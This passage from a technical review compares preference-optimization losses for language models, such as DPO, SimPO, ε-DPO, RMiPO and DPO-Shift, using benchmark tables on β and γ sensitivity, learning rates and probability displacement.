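SimPO may be less sensitive to β. When Liao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO, every β they tried except 0.01 gave much worse MT-Bench scores, some below the SFT model's. With SimPO, changing either β or γ could improve the score. In their four main set-ups, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was also 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. But SimPO was worse at following precise instructions, scoring 46.9 on IFEval against DPO's 51.8 with Mistral 7B Instruct, and 65.0 against 67.6 with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

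### Adapting the loss to each pair

β-DPO worked better when it adjusted β for a whole batch than for each pair. ε-DPO, the method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, makes smaller adjustments to individual pairs. It asks whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses more clearly. Answering this takes no extra training, because in DPO's ideal solution a change from β to β′ multiplies every log-ratio log(π/π_ref) by β/β′. The method can therefore estimate the other model from the outputs of the current and reference models. It lowers β slightly if a lower value would help, raises it if a higher value would, and otherwise leaves it alone.

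RMiPO, from Liao and colleagues, keeps β fixed and adapts SimPO's target γ. It uses the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response:

PMI(y, x) = log π(y | x) − log π(y)

This measures how much the prompt raises the response's log-probability. A bland reply such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt, so its PMI is low. If D is the chosen response's PMI minus the rejected one's, the target is

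γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, D))

For example, if γ_min is 0.5 and γ_max is 1.5, the target is 1.5 when D is zero or negative, 0.87 when D is 1, and 0.55 when D is 3. The loss therefore saturates sooner on pairs the model already separates clearly, and training concentrates on the others.

Liao and colleagues adapt γ instead of β, arguing that β mainly rescales gradients. But β also determines how quickly a pair saturates, and they acknowledge that RMiPO still needs a reasonable β. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from their comparison, in which they tuned the other methods within recommended ranges.

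| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| ε-DPO | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

These gains may not come from adapting the loss to each pair. SimPER has no β or γ to adapt, yet its scores are within 0.6 points of RMiPO's in every setup. IPO scored below DPO throughout, so a finite target for the margin did not improve chat quality here.

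### Which learning rates the studies tested

A better score at one learning rate does not show that a loss tolerates higher rates. The table lists the learning rates used in the main experiments on six of the methods, and the settings each method adds to DPO.

| Method | Added settings | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| MinorDPO | None | 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO-Shift | f | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gate-DPO | τ and a | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
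| AdaDPO | Maximum of c | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Reward calibration | Amount of smoothing | One per model, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SquaredPO | None | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Extra settings also give a new loss more chances to beat DPO by luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues reduced this advantage by tuning eight losses on the same models and data, and found mostly small differences. Their study casts doubt on claims of better quality. It does not test whether any loss tolerates larger steps, because they tried no learning rate above 10⁻⁶.

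Kruzhilov's centred-softplus loss makes the SGD learning rate easier to transfer from one β to another, but it does not change the balance between the chosen and rejected responses.

### Preventing displacement does not always improve quality

If most displacement is benign, preventing it may bring little benefit. DPO-Shift is a good test of this because f controls how much probability the chosen response keeps. Yang and colleagues measured MT-Bench scores for two models trained on UltraFeedback.

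| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Both models scored lower than with DPO at every fixed f of 0.75 or less. Lower values keep the chosen response more likely, but the model learns less about how it differs from the rejected one. Even the small change to 0.95 reduced perplexity on held-out chosen responses from 19.0 to 4.5, meaning the model predicted them far better. MT-Bench scores at 0.95 were no higher than DPO's for either model.

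Similarly, SquaredPO had reduced displacement after one epoch but did not improve on DPO's benchmark results. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.2 per cent against DPO's 29.6, and the two were level on MT-Bench.

Some quality tests also favour losses that protect the chosen response. When Yang and colleagues asked a judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, DPO-Shift with f near 1 consistently beat DPO. Mouiche and Bahi judged answers only by how close they were in meaning to a reference answer. Gate-DPO and the other gated losses won 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons on 30 prompts, but both the gated and ungated models often repeated themselves.

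Protecting the chosen response's probability matters more when the alternatives are harmful, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where an SFT term kept the refusal rate from falling.
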